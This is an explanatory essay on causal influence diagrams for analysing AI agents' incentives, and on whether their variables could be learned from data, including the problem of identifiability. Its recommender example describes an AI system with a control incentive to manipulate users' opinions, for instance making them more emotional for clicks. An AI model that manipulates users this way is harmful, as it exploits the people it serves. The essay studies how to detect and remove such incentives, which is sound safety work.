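# Can the variables for analysing AI agents' incentives be learned?

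## Incentive analysis and its hand-chosen variables

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decision, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and other relevant parts of the world. Its arrows run from cause to effect. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to work out what incentives a training setup gives an AI system, ideally before training begins. The technique combines influence diagrams, which decision analysts have long used to help people make good choices, with the mathematical theory of causality associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

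Most of the theory of incentive analysis concerns what follows from a diagram once its nodes, the variables, have been chosen. So far, people have chosen them using their own sense of what matters. Two research programmes bear on whether a machine could learn them instead. Causal representation learning seeks methods and theorems for recovering hidden causal variables from raw observations. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has compact high-level summaries that a wide range of minds will learn to use. Judging either programme requires knowing how incentive analysis uses its variables.

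### Causal models

A structural causal model has background variables, whose values are set outside the model with given probabilities, and other variables, each of which is a fixed function of other variables in the model. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden as their example in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. It rains with probability 30%. The sprinkler is on whenever it is not raining. The grass is green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler is on.

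An intervention changes the model's functions. Switching the sprinkler off by hand, written $do(S=\text{off})$, replaces the function that tied the sprinkler to the weather with the constant "off". A neighbour who merely sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining, so the grass will certainly be green. If the neighbour instead turns it off, the weather is unaffected, and the grass will be green with probability 30%. Records of the sprinkler and the grass in the undisturbed garden would show green grass every day, so nobody could work out the 30% from those records alone.

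Turning the sprinkler off by hand is a perfect intervention because it cuts the variable off from its causes. A soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on its causes, as when a faulty rain sensor makes the sprinkler come on during some showers too. The same model can also be used to work out what would have happened if a variable had been different. If the sprinkler was on and the grass was green, then it was not raining, so the grass would not have been green with the sprinkler off.

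If the neighbour keeps a diary of the sprinkler and the grass but never notes the weather, rain is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly but it helps generate what the diary contains. If a camera replaces the diary, rain, sprinkler and grass are all latent, because the camera records only the brightness of pixels.

### From causes to incentives

To turn a causal graph into a causal influence diagram, the modeller marks each node as one of three types. Decision nodes are what the agent chooses, utility nodes are what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes are everything else. In the garden, rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is the decision of its owner, Mr Jones, and the greenness of the grass is his utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The model doesn't specify the decision's function. The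 agent supplies it by choosing a policy, a rule from what it observes to what it does. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

To identify what such an agent has reason to control, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), at first counted an incentive wherever the agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. This standard is too broad because, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues observed in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), it always gives a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program has no way to cause it. They narrowed the idea to influence the agent actually has. The version now in use, called an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021).

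In words, an agent has a control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its expected utility by way of its influence on $X$. For the formal version, let $D$ be the decision and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision went on having all its other effects. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some set of observations $o$ that the agent may face and some alternative decision $d$ give

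$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid o; \pi^*] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o; \pi^*].$$

In a later post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, the incentive exists.

The definition is attractive because it can be checked by inspecting the diagram. A diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. One direction of the proof is almost immediate. If there is no path from the decision $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, and if there is no path from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not affect utility. In either case the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no control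 incentive. For the other direction, Carey and colleagues construct an example in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and everything else is set to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and giving $X$ the value it would have had under the choice 0 reduces utility to 0.

A path shows that the diagram admits an incentive, meaning that some choice of functions would produce it. A particular system's functions may be different, so the test can find incentives that the system lacks. The test also shows only whether an incentive is present or absent for each variable, not how strong it is. A finding of absence is firmer than a finding of presence because it holds for every set of functions that fits the diagram. People making a safety argument would rely on findings of absence, which is a problem if the diagram's nodes are wrong.

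The companion notion is the response incentive, which a variable has if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be an intervention $do(X=x)$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables such that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the weather forecast, and on the weather behind it, but none on whether his newspaper arrived. The test is again whether a path exists, this time from $X$ to the decision, after deleting the arrows from observations that give the agent no further information about its utility. Everitt and colleagues give an uncomfortable example, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They suppose that race affects which school a student attends, and school affects performance, while gender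 affects neither. The predictor then has no response incentive on gender, but it has one on race, even though race is not among its inputs.

### The recommender

A content recommender, which picks posts for a user of a social media site, is the standard example of an unintended control incentive. The system chooses posts using a model of the user's initial opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and posts and later opinions together determine the clicks, which are the system's utility. Because there is a path from posts through later opinions to clicks, the diagram admits a control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, if more emotional users are easier to predict, a recommender could get more clicks by making users more emotional.

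Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks. Posts still change opinions, but there is no longer an arrow from influenced opinions to utility, so the control incentive disappears. The system still has a reason to choose posts the original user would have liked.

Much depends on the click model, which must predict what the user would have clicked on before the system's posts had any effect. The designers might achieve this by training it on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as proxies for one another. A recommender with no incentive to control opinions may have an incentive to control another variable, which could lead it to show the same posts.

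### What it takes to be a variable

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) states that it should be fully clear both how to measure each variable in a causal model and how to intervene on it, since otherwise its causal relations to other variables are ill-defined. A sprinkler easily meets this requirement, because one can look to see whether water is coming out and can turn the tap. "Influenced user opinions" is easy to write as a label in a causal diagram, but it is harder to say how to measure it or intervene on it.

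A user's opinions are harder to measure and to set. A questionnaire could give a different result from a record of which articles the user finishes. The obvious way to set an opinion is to show the user some content, which the recommender's decision already does. This problem is older than AI safety. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues report that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected in 1995 that the meaning of Pearl's interventions is sometimes unclear, and asked what it would mean to intervene on a person's sex.

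The discussion beneath Hammond and colleagues' post includes an example of a measurement error. A sensor is meant to start the sprinkler when it detects a violet cube on the lawn. The gardener puts out a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to a human eye but does not register as violet on the sensor, and returns a week later to dead grass. The word "violet" meant one variable for the gardener and another for the sensor. A reply in the thread, apparently from Hammond or a co-author, accepts this but holds that the causal relations between variables are objective once there is an agreed way to observe and to set each one. Anyone who runs the experiment will then find the same distribution of outcomes. The variables still have to be chosen, and whether the world itself favours one choice over another is a separate dispute.

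### Where the hand choice enters

The incentive papers acknowledge that their analysis depends on the modeller. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list among their limitations that the diagram must be known, and hope for more systematic modelling principles. Two years later, Everitt and colleagues say that the causal relationships must be known too, and add that these often follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. That is fair for a node like "reward", which an engineer wrote into the code, but not for the user's opinions, which no engineer designed.

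*Discovering Agents* replaces some of the modeller's judgement with experiments. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right ($D$). It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise ($X$). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse either gets it or does not ($U$). Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which governs how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are the mouse's policy for $D$, the slipperiness of the ice for $X$, and the placing of the cheese for $U$.

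The algorithm then uses real or hypothetical experiments on all six variables. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, it holds the rest fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. The mouse's policy changes if the cheese is shifted to the left in a way the mouse can learn about. It also changes if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. A further experiment separates these cases by making getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The policy then stops responding to the ice, because position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing lies downstream of the cheese, so the response to the cheese cannot disappear in that way. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese as utility and the choice of direction as a decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under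 five assumptions, including that agents are perfectly rational and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic mechanism on any variable.

Mechanisms also expose a gap in the recommender analysis. Suppose the engineers fit the click model to past user data, as is common. If people began to react differently to recommended posts, the data would change, which would change the click model and then the policy. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on them. If the click model were obtained another way, this dependence might not arise. The original diagram is the same in both cases, but its finding of "no control incentive" is reliable only when the dependence is absent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is trustworthy only when no mechanism other than a decision's responds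 to other mechanisms.

The algorithm catches real modelling mistakes, but only among variables that someone has already supplied. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it finds the structure "from a given set of variables, but not how to choose them". The abstract of the journal version, as reprinted in 2024, includes the same qualification. They offer tips for choosing variables. Variables should represent things the modeller is concerned with, the values of each should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another.

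The choice of variables can change the algorithm's output. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility. It labels the thermometer a decision if the blueprint is left out, and a utility if correctness is left out instead. Kenton and colleagues regard each answer as reasonable in its context, and they accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the related objection that the method does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. It argues that essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds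 an agent only when they are included.

### How the question of learning them arose

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group on causal incentives in late 2020, and much of the research above comes from its members. DeepMind announced *Discovering Agents* on 18 August 2022. On 4 October, Phillip Lippe gave the group a talk called *Learning Causal Variables from Temporal Observations*. Lippe had worked on CITRIS, a method for identifying causal variables from sequences of observations in which interventions occur. According to his abstract, the talk was an overview of recent advances in causal representation learning and their "possible relations to causal incentives analysis in AGI safety". The connection is appealing because incentive analysis had algorithms that needed variables, which causal representation learning was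 trying to extract from data.

The natural abstraction hypothesis came up separately in the thread about the violet cube. The commenter who told that story credited the hypothesis to the researcher John Wentworth and argued that observers have no guarantee of sharing a frame unless something like it is true. The apparent author replied that in practice there usually seems to be no problem if people check their sensors and their words, but that there could conceivably be one with superintelligent systems.

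## What learned variables must satisfy

A program that learns variables from data outputs numbers with no words attached. Suppose someone trains one on a recommender's logs and gets forty quantities that together describe the users and the site. An analyst who wants to build a causal influence diagram from them, and to trust what it implies, needs five things to be true:

1. Interventions on each variable are well defined, so that different ways of setting it to the same value have the same effect on the agent's utility.
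2. Incentive verdicts, the answers "present" or "absent" for each variable, survive any re-description of the world that the learning method leaves open.
3. The quantities of safety interest are among the variables.
4. A person can tell which variable is which.
5. The set can grow with the environment.

A learning method must achieve the coverage and labelling that a person provides without noticing when they draw a diagram by hand and write "user opinions" in one of the nodes.

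### Interventions with more than one meaning

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and researchers tested the idea by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. In some trials, higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and in others to less. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflicting results to the choice of total cholesterol as the variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Citing the American Heart Association, they say that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both raise the total, but they have opposite effects on the risk. Setting total cholesterol to 200 is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on the mix of LDL and HDL.

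An ambiguous variable can hide an incentive. Suppose an AI system chooses between two diets, and its utility is the patient's freedom from heart disease. One diet adds ten units of LDL and the other adds ten units of HDL. Total cholesterol is the same under both, so setting it to the value it would have had under the other diet changes nothing, and the variable has no control incentive. But the system affects the patient's heart only through cholesterol, and a diagram with separate nodes for LDL and HDL would show this.

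Rubenstein and colleagues give a precise condition for when a coarse model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Let $M_X$ be the detailed model, $M_Y$ the coarse one, and $\tau$ the function that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones, as addition computes total cholesterol from LDL and HDL. Each model has a list of allowed perfect interventions. $M_Y$ is an exact transformation of $M_X$ if some map $\omega$ pairs every detailed intervention $i$ with a coarse one such that

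$$\tau\big(\mathbb{P}_X^{do(i)}\big) = \mathbb{P}_Y^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

In words, intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as making the matching intervention on the summary. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, since otherwise nobody could carry it out. Finally, $\omega$ must preserve order, so if one detailed intervention extends another by fixing further variables, their coarse versions must not conflict. Otherwise, leaving the detailed system alone could count as intervening on the coarse one.

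Total cholesterol fails the test. An experimenter can set it to 200 by fixing LDL at 150 and HDL at 50, or by fixing both at 100. Both interventions have to match "set the total to 200" in the coarse model, because no other coarse intervention fixes the total there and leaves heart disease free to vary. But the coarse model has only one distribution of heart disease for that intervention, while the detailed model has two, one for each way of fixing LDL and HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues prove, however, that averages pass in one kind of linear model if every detailed cause has the same total effect on the detailed outcomes and experimenters only set all the causes together.

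This condition has limits. According to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities and allowed interventions can mask large differences between models. The paper's own framework avoids this problem because it imposes consistency independently of the probabilities. Exactness is also relative to a more detailed model that somebody already trusts, and that model's variables need justifying in turn. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of the 2017 paper, accepts this regress and proposes to stop it at physics or computation. Under this proposal, the variables used by the agent-finding algorithm of *Discovering Agents* would have to be an exact transformation of the computational graph of the whole training run. This standard is at least definite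 for software, because engineers can inspect and edit every number, but they have no comparable record of a user's mind.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, emphasises that whether an intervention is well defined also depends on the effect one cares about. Total cholesterol may be a poor cause of heart disease but a good cause of something else. In a control incentive the effect of interest is the agent's utility, so the same variable can be sound in one diagram and useless in another. Total cholesterol would be the right node if the diet system earned its reward for lowering the laboratory's reading of it. Dong would tolerate some ambiguity in exchange for variables that are easier to measure and apply more widely. Ambiguity is harder to accept when judging incentives, because the definition counts any difference in expected utility, however small. Casini,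 Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that ambiguous variables can also mislead the standard algorithms that search data for a causal graph, so problems can arise before anyone assesses an incentive.

Before seeing any experimental results, someone must also decide what counts as intervening on a learned variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates why with a dialogue. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5, and $A$ changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and he keeps trying until the result agrees with her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the predicted distribution, no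 experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data. They also show that four reasonable-looking conditions on matching actions to interventions together force this circular reading. One way to avoid it is to require that actions correspond to perfect interventions, which allows experiments to refute the total-cholesterol model.

### A re-description that creates an incentive

Even when interventions are well defined, several descriptions of the same world may fit a learning method's data and assumptions. The method then identifies the latent variables only up to some class of transformations, and how narrow that class is depends on the theorem behind the method. A small constructed example shows why the class matters.

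An agent chooses $D$, which is 0 or 1. The state of the world has two parts: $A = D$, which copies the decision, and $B = \varepsilon$, which is noise, such as a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1. Utility is $U = B$. $A$ does not affect utility and the decision cannot influence $B$, so there is no control incentive on either variable, and the agent's choice makes no difference to its utility.

Now describe the same state by $P = A + B$ and $Q = A - B$. No information is lost, because $A = (P+Q)/2$ and $B = (P-Q)/2$. The functions of the new model are

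$$P = D + \varepsilon, \qquad Q = 2D - P, \qquad U = \frac{P - Q}{2}.$$

The middle equation comes from substituting $\varepsilon = P - D$ into $Q = D - \varepsilon$. It is needed because the models of Everitt and colleagues give each variable its own independent noise, so $P$ and $Q$ cannot share $\varepsilon$.

Say the agent chooses 1 and the coin comes up 1. Then $P = 2$, $Q = 0$ and $U = 1$. Had the agent chosen 0, $P$ would have been 1. Set $P$ to 1 while leaving the decision at 1, as the definition of a control incentive requires, and $Q$ becomes $2 - 1 = 1$, so utility falls to 0. If the agent had really chosen 0, utility would have stayed at 1. In general, with $P_d = d + \varepsilon$,

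$$\mathcal{U}_{P_d} = \frac{P_d - (2D - P_d)}{2} = P_d - D = U + (d - D).$$

The formal definition has to hold for every optimal policy, but Carey and colleagues let the alternative $d$ vary from one policy to the next. Here every policy is optimal, since none affects utility. The agent observes nothing, so there is only one situation to consider, and for a policy that chooses 1 with probability $p$, the expected difference is $d - p$. Choosing $d = 1$ makes this nonzero unless $p$ is 1, in which case $d = 0$ does, so $P$ has a control incentive. A definition that fixed $d$ first would give the opposite result, because no single $d$ makes the difference nonzero for every policy. $Q$ also has a control incentive, because setting it to its value under $d$ changes utility by $(D - d)/2$.

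The false incentive arises because intervening on $P$ means, in the original variables, changing $B$, the one part of the state that the agent cannot affect. Setting $P$ to $p$ while holding $D$ fixed leaves $A$ equal to $D$ but changes $B$ to $p - D$.

The exactness condition does not rule this out by itself. If the only allowed interventions are on the decision, the model with $P$ and $Q$ is an exact transformation of the original. If intervening on $A$ alone is also allowed, the transformation is no longer exact, because fixing $A$ leaves both $P$ and $Q$ varying with the coin, and no perfect intervention in the new model does that. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studies a similar case, with the positions of two particles in place of $A$ and $B$. Moving one particle changes both mixtures of the positions, and changing one mixture alone moves both particles. The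 algebra is symmetric, so it can't show which pair is the right one. Physics can show this for particles, because they are in different places and changing one mixture alone would require a faster-than-light signal. Spirtes doubts that this helps with properties like GDP and inflation, which do not occupy separate regions of space. The same problem seems to apply to a user's opinions and interests.

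In the new graph, the decision influences utility along three paths, with effects of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. These cancel exactly, so the example may depend on a coincidence. Many causal search algorithms assume faithfulness, which excludes such cancellations, and Spirtes notes that in several standard families of models they occur with probability zero if one picks the parameters at random. A method that assumed faithfulness would have reason to prefer $A$ and $B$.

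### A re-description that hides an incentive

Faithfulness does not help in this way when a re-description removes an incentive. This is the more dangerous mistake, because safety arguments rely on finding that an incentive is absent. In a simple recommender, suppose the content shown is $R = D$, the user's later opinion is $O = R + \varepsilon$, and clicks are $U = O$. The best policy chooses $D = 1$, and giving the opinion the value it would have had under $D = 0$ lowers the system's utility by one unit. The system therefore has a control incentive on the user's opinion.

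We can replace $O$ with $O' = O - R$, which is again invertible. Then $O' = \varepsilon$ and $U = R + O'$. The decision does not influence $O'$, so $O'$ has no control incentive. Both graphs have three arrows, and neither relies on a cancellation. $O'$ is a sensible quantity, the user's opinion net of what the site has shown, and it is correlated with the opinion itself. An analyst who labelled $O'$ "user opinions" because of that correlation would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to change them. The remaining incentive, on $R$, would not cause concern, since a recommender is supposed to control what it shows.

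Mixing can also distort response incentives. Suppose a predictor sees two independent coin flips, $A$ and $B$, and earns a point for matching $A$. It has a response incentive on $A$ and none on $B$. If the variables are instead $P = A + B$ and $Q = A - B$, it has a response incentive on both, because changing either one can change $A$. If $B$ stood for an applicant's gender, fairness auditors using $P$ and $Q$ could not show that the predictor ignores gender, because neither variable represents gender alone.

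### Re-descriptions that leave verdicts intact

Some freedom is harmless. Permuting the names of variables changes nothing in the definitions, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that it is always an exact transformation. Rescaling variables one at a time is safe too. Let $X' = g(X)$ for an invertible function $g$, and rewrite every function that used $X$ so that it first applies $g^{-1}$ to $X'$. The value of $X'$ under decision $d$ is then $g(X_d)$, and setting $X'$ to $g(X_d)$ has exactly the effect that setting $X$ to $X_d$ had before. Hence

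$$\mathcal{U}_{X'_d} = \mathcal{U}_{X_d},$$

and the control verdict is the same. The response verdict is also the same, since $do(X = x)$ and $do(X' = g(x))$ are one intervention under two names. Spirtes draws the line in the same place with everyday quantities: nobody minds whether height is in inches or feet, but height plus weight and height minus weight are another matter.

The utility node is an exception, because a learning method that recovered utility only up to an arbitrary rescaling could change which policies are optimal, and every verdict depends on those policies. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility prefers a certain 3 to an even chance of 0 or 5, which is worth 2.5 on average. If the utilities are squared, the agent prefers the gamble, which is now worth 12.5 on average, to the certain 9. The problem may not matter much in practice, because designers usually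 already have the reward function.

Many methods fall in between and recover blocks of variables. Each learned block contains the same information as some group of true variables, but may mix the group's members together. One can treat the block as a single variable whose value is a list. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does so for causal influence diagrams in general, noting that a set of random variables is equivalent to one set-valued variable. The argument for rescaling then applies to the block as a whole, so no invertible mixing inside the block changes the verdict about it. In the coin example, setting $P$ and $Q$ together to their values under $d$ leaves $U = \varepsilon$, so the pair has no control incentive, and neither does the pair $A$ and $B$.

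This implies less about the block's members. If the path test clears the block, it also clears every member, and mixing cannot change that. Otherwise the members remain in doubt. The path test does not clear the block of $A$ and $B$, because the decision influences one member and the other influences utility. The full definition does clear it, but a block can pass the full definition while its members fail, if their effects cancel, as those of $P$ and $Q$ do. So a block that contains the user's opinions is useful mainly when the decision cannot influence the block at all, or when the block has no effect on utility.

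### Coverage, labels and growth

A model can predict the effects of interventions correctly and still omit a variable whose incentives we need to check. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if nobody intervenes on a variable in an acyclic model, one can drop it and the smaller model will still predict the effects of interventions on the other variables exactly. Dropping the opinion from the crude recommender leaves $U = R + \varepsilon$. Every prediction about posts and clicks is still correct, but the model no longer has an opinion node to check for incentives. *Path-Specific Objectives* is about "delicate" parts of the state, which an agent should not use as a means to an end. It recommends causal influence diagrams because they represent different parts of the state explicitly. That advantage is lost if the learned variables omit the delicate part or spread it across several nodes.

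Labels are a separate problem, because relabelling the variables leaves the verdicts correct but makes them unusable. An analyst who knows that variable 17 has a control incentive and variable 23 does not may have two correct verdicts without knowing whether to worry. A person could identify variable 17 by changing something familiar and checking whether the variable changes too, or by comparing it with examples that people have labelled. The case of $O'$ shows that a good correlation is not enough to identify a variable. Rescaling is a smaller problem, because the method may not determine whether a higher number means more polarised or less.

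Adding variables to a model can change the conclusions already drawn from it. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, studies this for judgements about what caused a particular event. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that records only the throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. If we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern proves that an event can switch between being a cause and not being one forever as we add variables, even if each addition preserves all the relations among the old ones. If the definition of causation also takes account of which situations are normal, a cause can become a non-cause but cannot change back.

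Adding variables is less of a problem for control incentives. Their definition refers only to the decision, what the agent observes, the variable in question and utility, so an added variable that leaves the relations among these as they were cannot affect whether a control incentive exists. But new variables often show that an old one was badly chosen, as LDL and HDL did for total cholesterol. A method that starts afresh on new data may also learn a different mixture of the old variables, in which case the analyst's labels and conclusions about incentives would no longer apply. Both problems would keep recurring in an open-ended environment, where new variables never stop appearing.

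### Comparison with Woodward's criteria

Philosophers of science face a version of the same problem. James Woodward's account of causal explanation relies on what would happen under interventions. Franklin-Hall (2014) objected in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that the account lacked effective constraints on the variables. Woodward has since proposed several criteria for good variables. They should have well-defined interventions, and people should be able to set them independently of one another. They should also give sparse graphs, with few arrows, and the relations between them should remain stable when background conditions change.

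Both lists require well-defined interventions, and Dong's work starts from Woodward's version of that requirement. Sparsity and stability are relevant to whether verdicts stay the same when the same system is described with different variables. The graph with $A$ and $B$ has two arrows and the one with $P$ and $Q$ has five, so a preference for sparse graphs favours the right pair. Sparsity cannot separate $O$ from $O'$, because each gives three arrows. Stability can help separate them if the data include users who react to posts with different strengths. If all users react with the same strength $k$, defining $O' = O - kR$ makes the user's opinion look unaffected. No single $k$ works for everyone once the strength varies, so $O'$ then depends on what the site showed, and the missing arrow returns.

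Scientists normally choose among variables that already have names, so Woodward's criteria do not deal with labels as a learning method must. Nor do they require that the variables include what a safety analyst cares about. Woodward does hold that the goal of an inquiry matters, and that once the goal is fixed, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. A later reply, *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, prefers to justify choices by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, which it calls the "tyranny of availability". For example, a recommender's logs record every click, but they capture users' opinions only as far as clicks reveal them.

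## When data determine the hidden variables

Many different sets of hidden variables could produce the same recommender logs. Theorems in causal representation learning state what additional data or assumptions a learner needs to narrow these to one set. These theorems matter for incentive analysis because any ambiguity beyond relabelling and rescaling the variables can change the conclusion about an agent's incentives.

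### Identifiability

The theorems assume that data arise in two steps. A structural causal model with an acyclic graph produces the values of the latent variables $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, and a mixing function $g$ turns those values into observations, $X = g(Z)$. For the camera in the garden, $Z$ contains the rain, the sprinkler and the grass, and $X$ contains the brightness of every pixel. The learner is given $X$ but not $g$ or the graph. Most results also require $g$ to be invertible, so that two different states of the garden never produce the same picture.

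So far the problem has no unique answer. For any invertible function $\xi$,

$$X = g(Z) = (g \circ \xi^{-1})(\xi(Z)),$$

so $\xi(Z)$ explains the pictures as well as $Z$ does, with a different mixing function. A theorem has to restrict the mixing function, the latent distribution or both until few choices of $\xi$ remain. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put many published results into this form. A re-description survives only if the new mixing function and the new latent distributions both still satisfy the model's assumptions.

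*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives a general definition of identification. Within a class of models, the data identify a target, meaning some feature of a model that one wants to know, if every model that produces the same distribution of observations gives the target the same value. The target might be a whole graph or a single causal effect. It could also be an incentive verdict, which the data might identify even if they leave some doubt about the variables.

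For the variables themselves, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, set a demanding target. Take any candidate set of latent variables $Z'$ with graph $G'$ that meets the assumptions and fits the data. The data identify $Z$ and its graph $G$ if there must then be a permutation $\pi$ and smooth invertible functions $\phi_i$ such that

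$$Z'_{\pi(i)} = \phi_i(Z_i) \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad Z'_{\pi(i)} \to Z'_{\pi(j)} \text{ in } G' \iff Z_i \to Z_j \text{ in } G.$$

In words, each candidate variable is a rescaled copy of exactly one true variable, and the arrows between the candidates match those between the true variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the condition on the variables component-wise identifiability, and contrasts it with block-level identifiability, a weaker condition in which only groups of variables match. Experiments on continuous variables cannot rule out the rescalings because, as von Kügelgen and colleagues prove, every intervention on the true variables has an equally simple counterpart on the rescaled ones that produces the same observations.

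### What a single dataset leaves open

Suppose two latent variables are independent and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A plot of many samples is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Turning it by 45 degrees (and flipping one axis) gives

$$Z_1' = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad Z_2' = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

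which are again independent standard Gaussians. Any linear mixture of the old pair is also a linear mixture of the new pair, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics. Apart from the factor of $\sqrt 2$, it is the same mixing that turned $A$ and $B$ into $P$ and $Q$ and created a false incentive.

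The ambiguity depends on the variables being Gaussian. If $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, then $P = A + B$ and $Q = A - B$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because $P = 2$ forces $Q$ to be 0. A method that requires independent latent variables can therefore rule out $P$ and $Q$. The general result is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Ni uses for a related purpose. If two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard signal-processing technique, relies on this to recover non-Gaussian sources from linear mixtures, up to order and scale.

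Independence is much less help once the mixing can be curved. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that with no limit on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), one can take any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. For continuous variables, a percentile does the job:

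$$u(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{P}(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The variable $u$ is the rank of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so $x_1$ and $u$ are independent, and together they determine both observations. If hidden variables only have to be independent and determine the observations, the brightness of an arbitrary pixel could count as one of the independent sources of a picture.

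*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result about methods that try to separate images into meaningful factors without labels. Suppose $Z$ consists of at least two independent latent variables with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(Z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $Z$, while every component of $f(Z)$ depends on every component of $Z$ almost everywhere. One can build such a function by stretching each variable into a standard Gaussian, rotating, and undoing the stretching. A method that uses only the observations cannot distinguish whether $Z$ or $f(Z)$ produced them, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

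The theorem covers independent latent variables and places no restrictions on the mixing function. Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold without independence. The theorem does not rule out that real images have structure a suitable method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state them openly.

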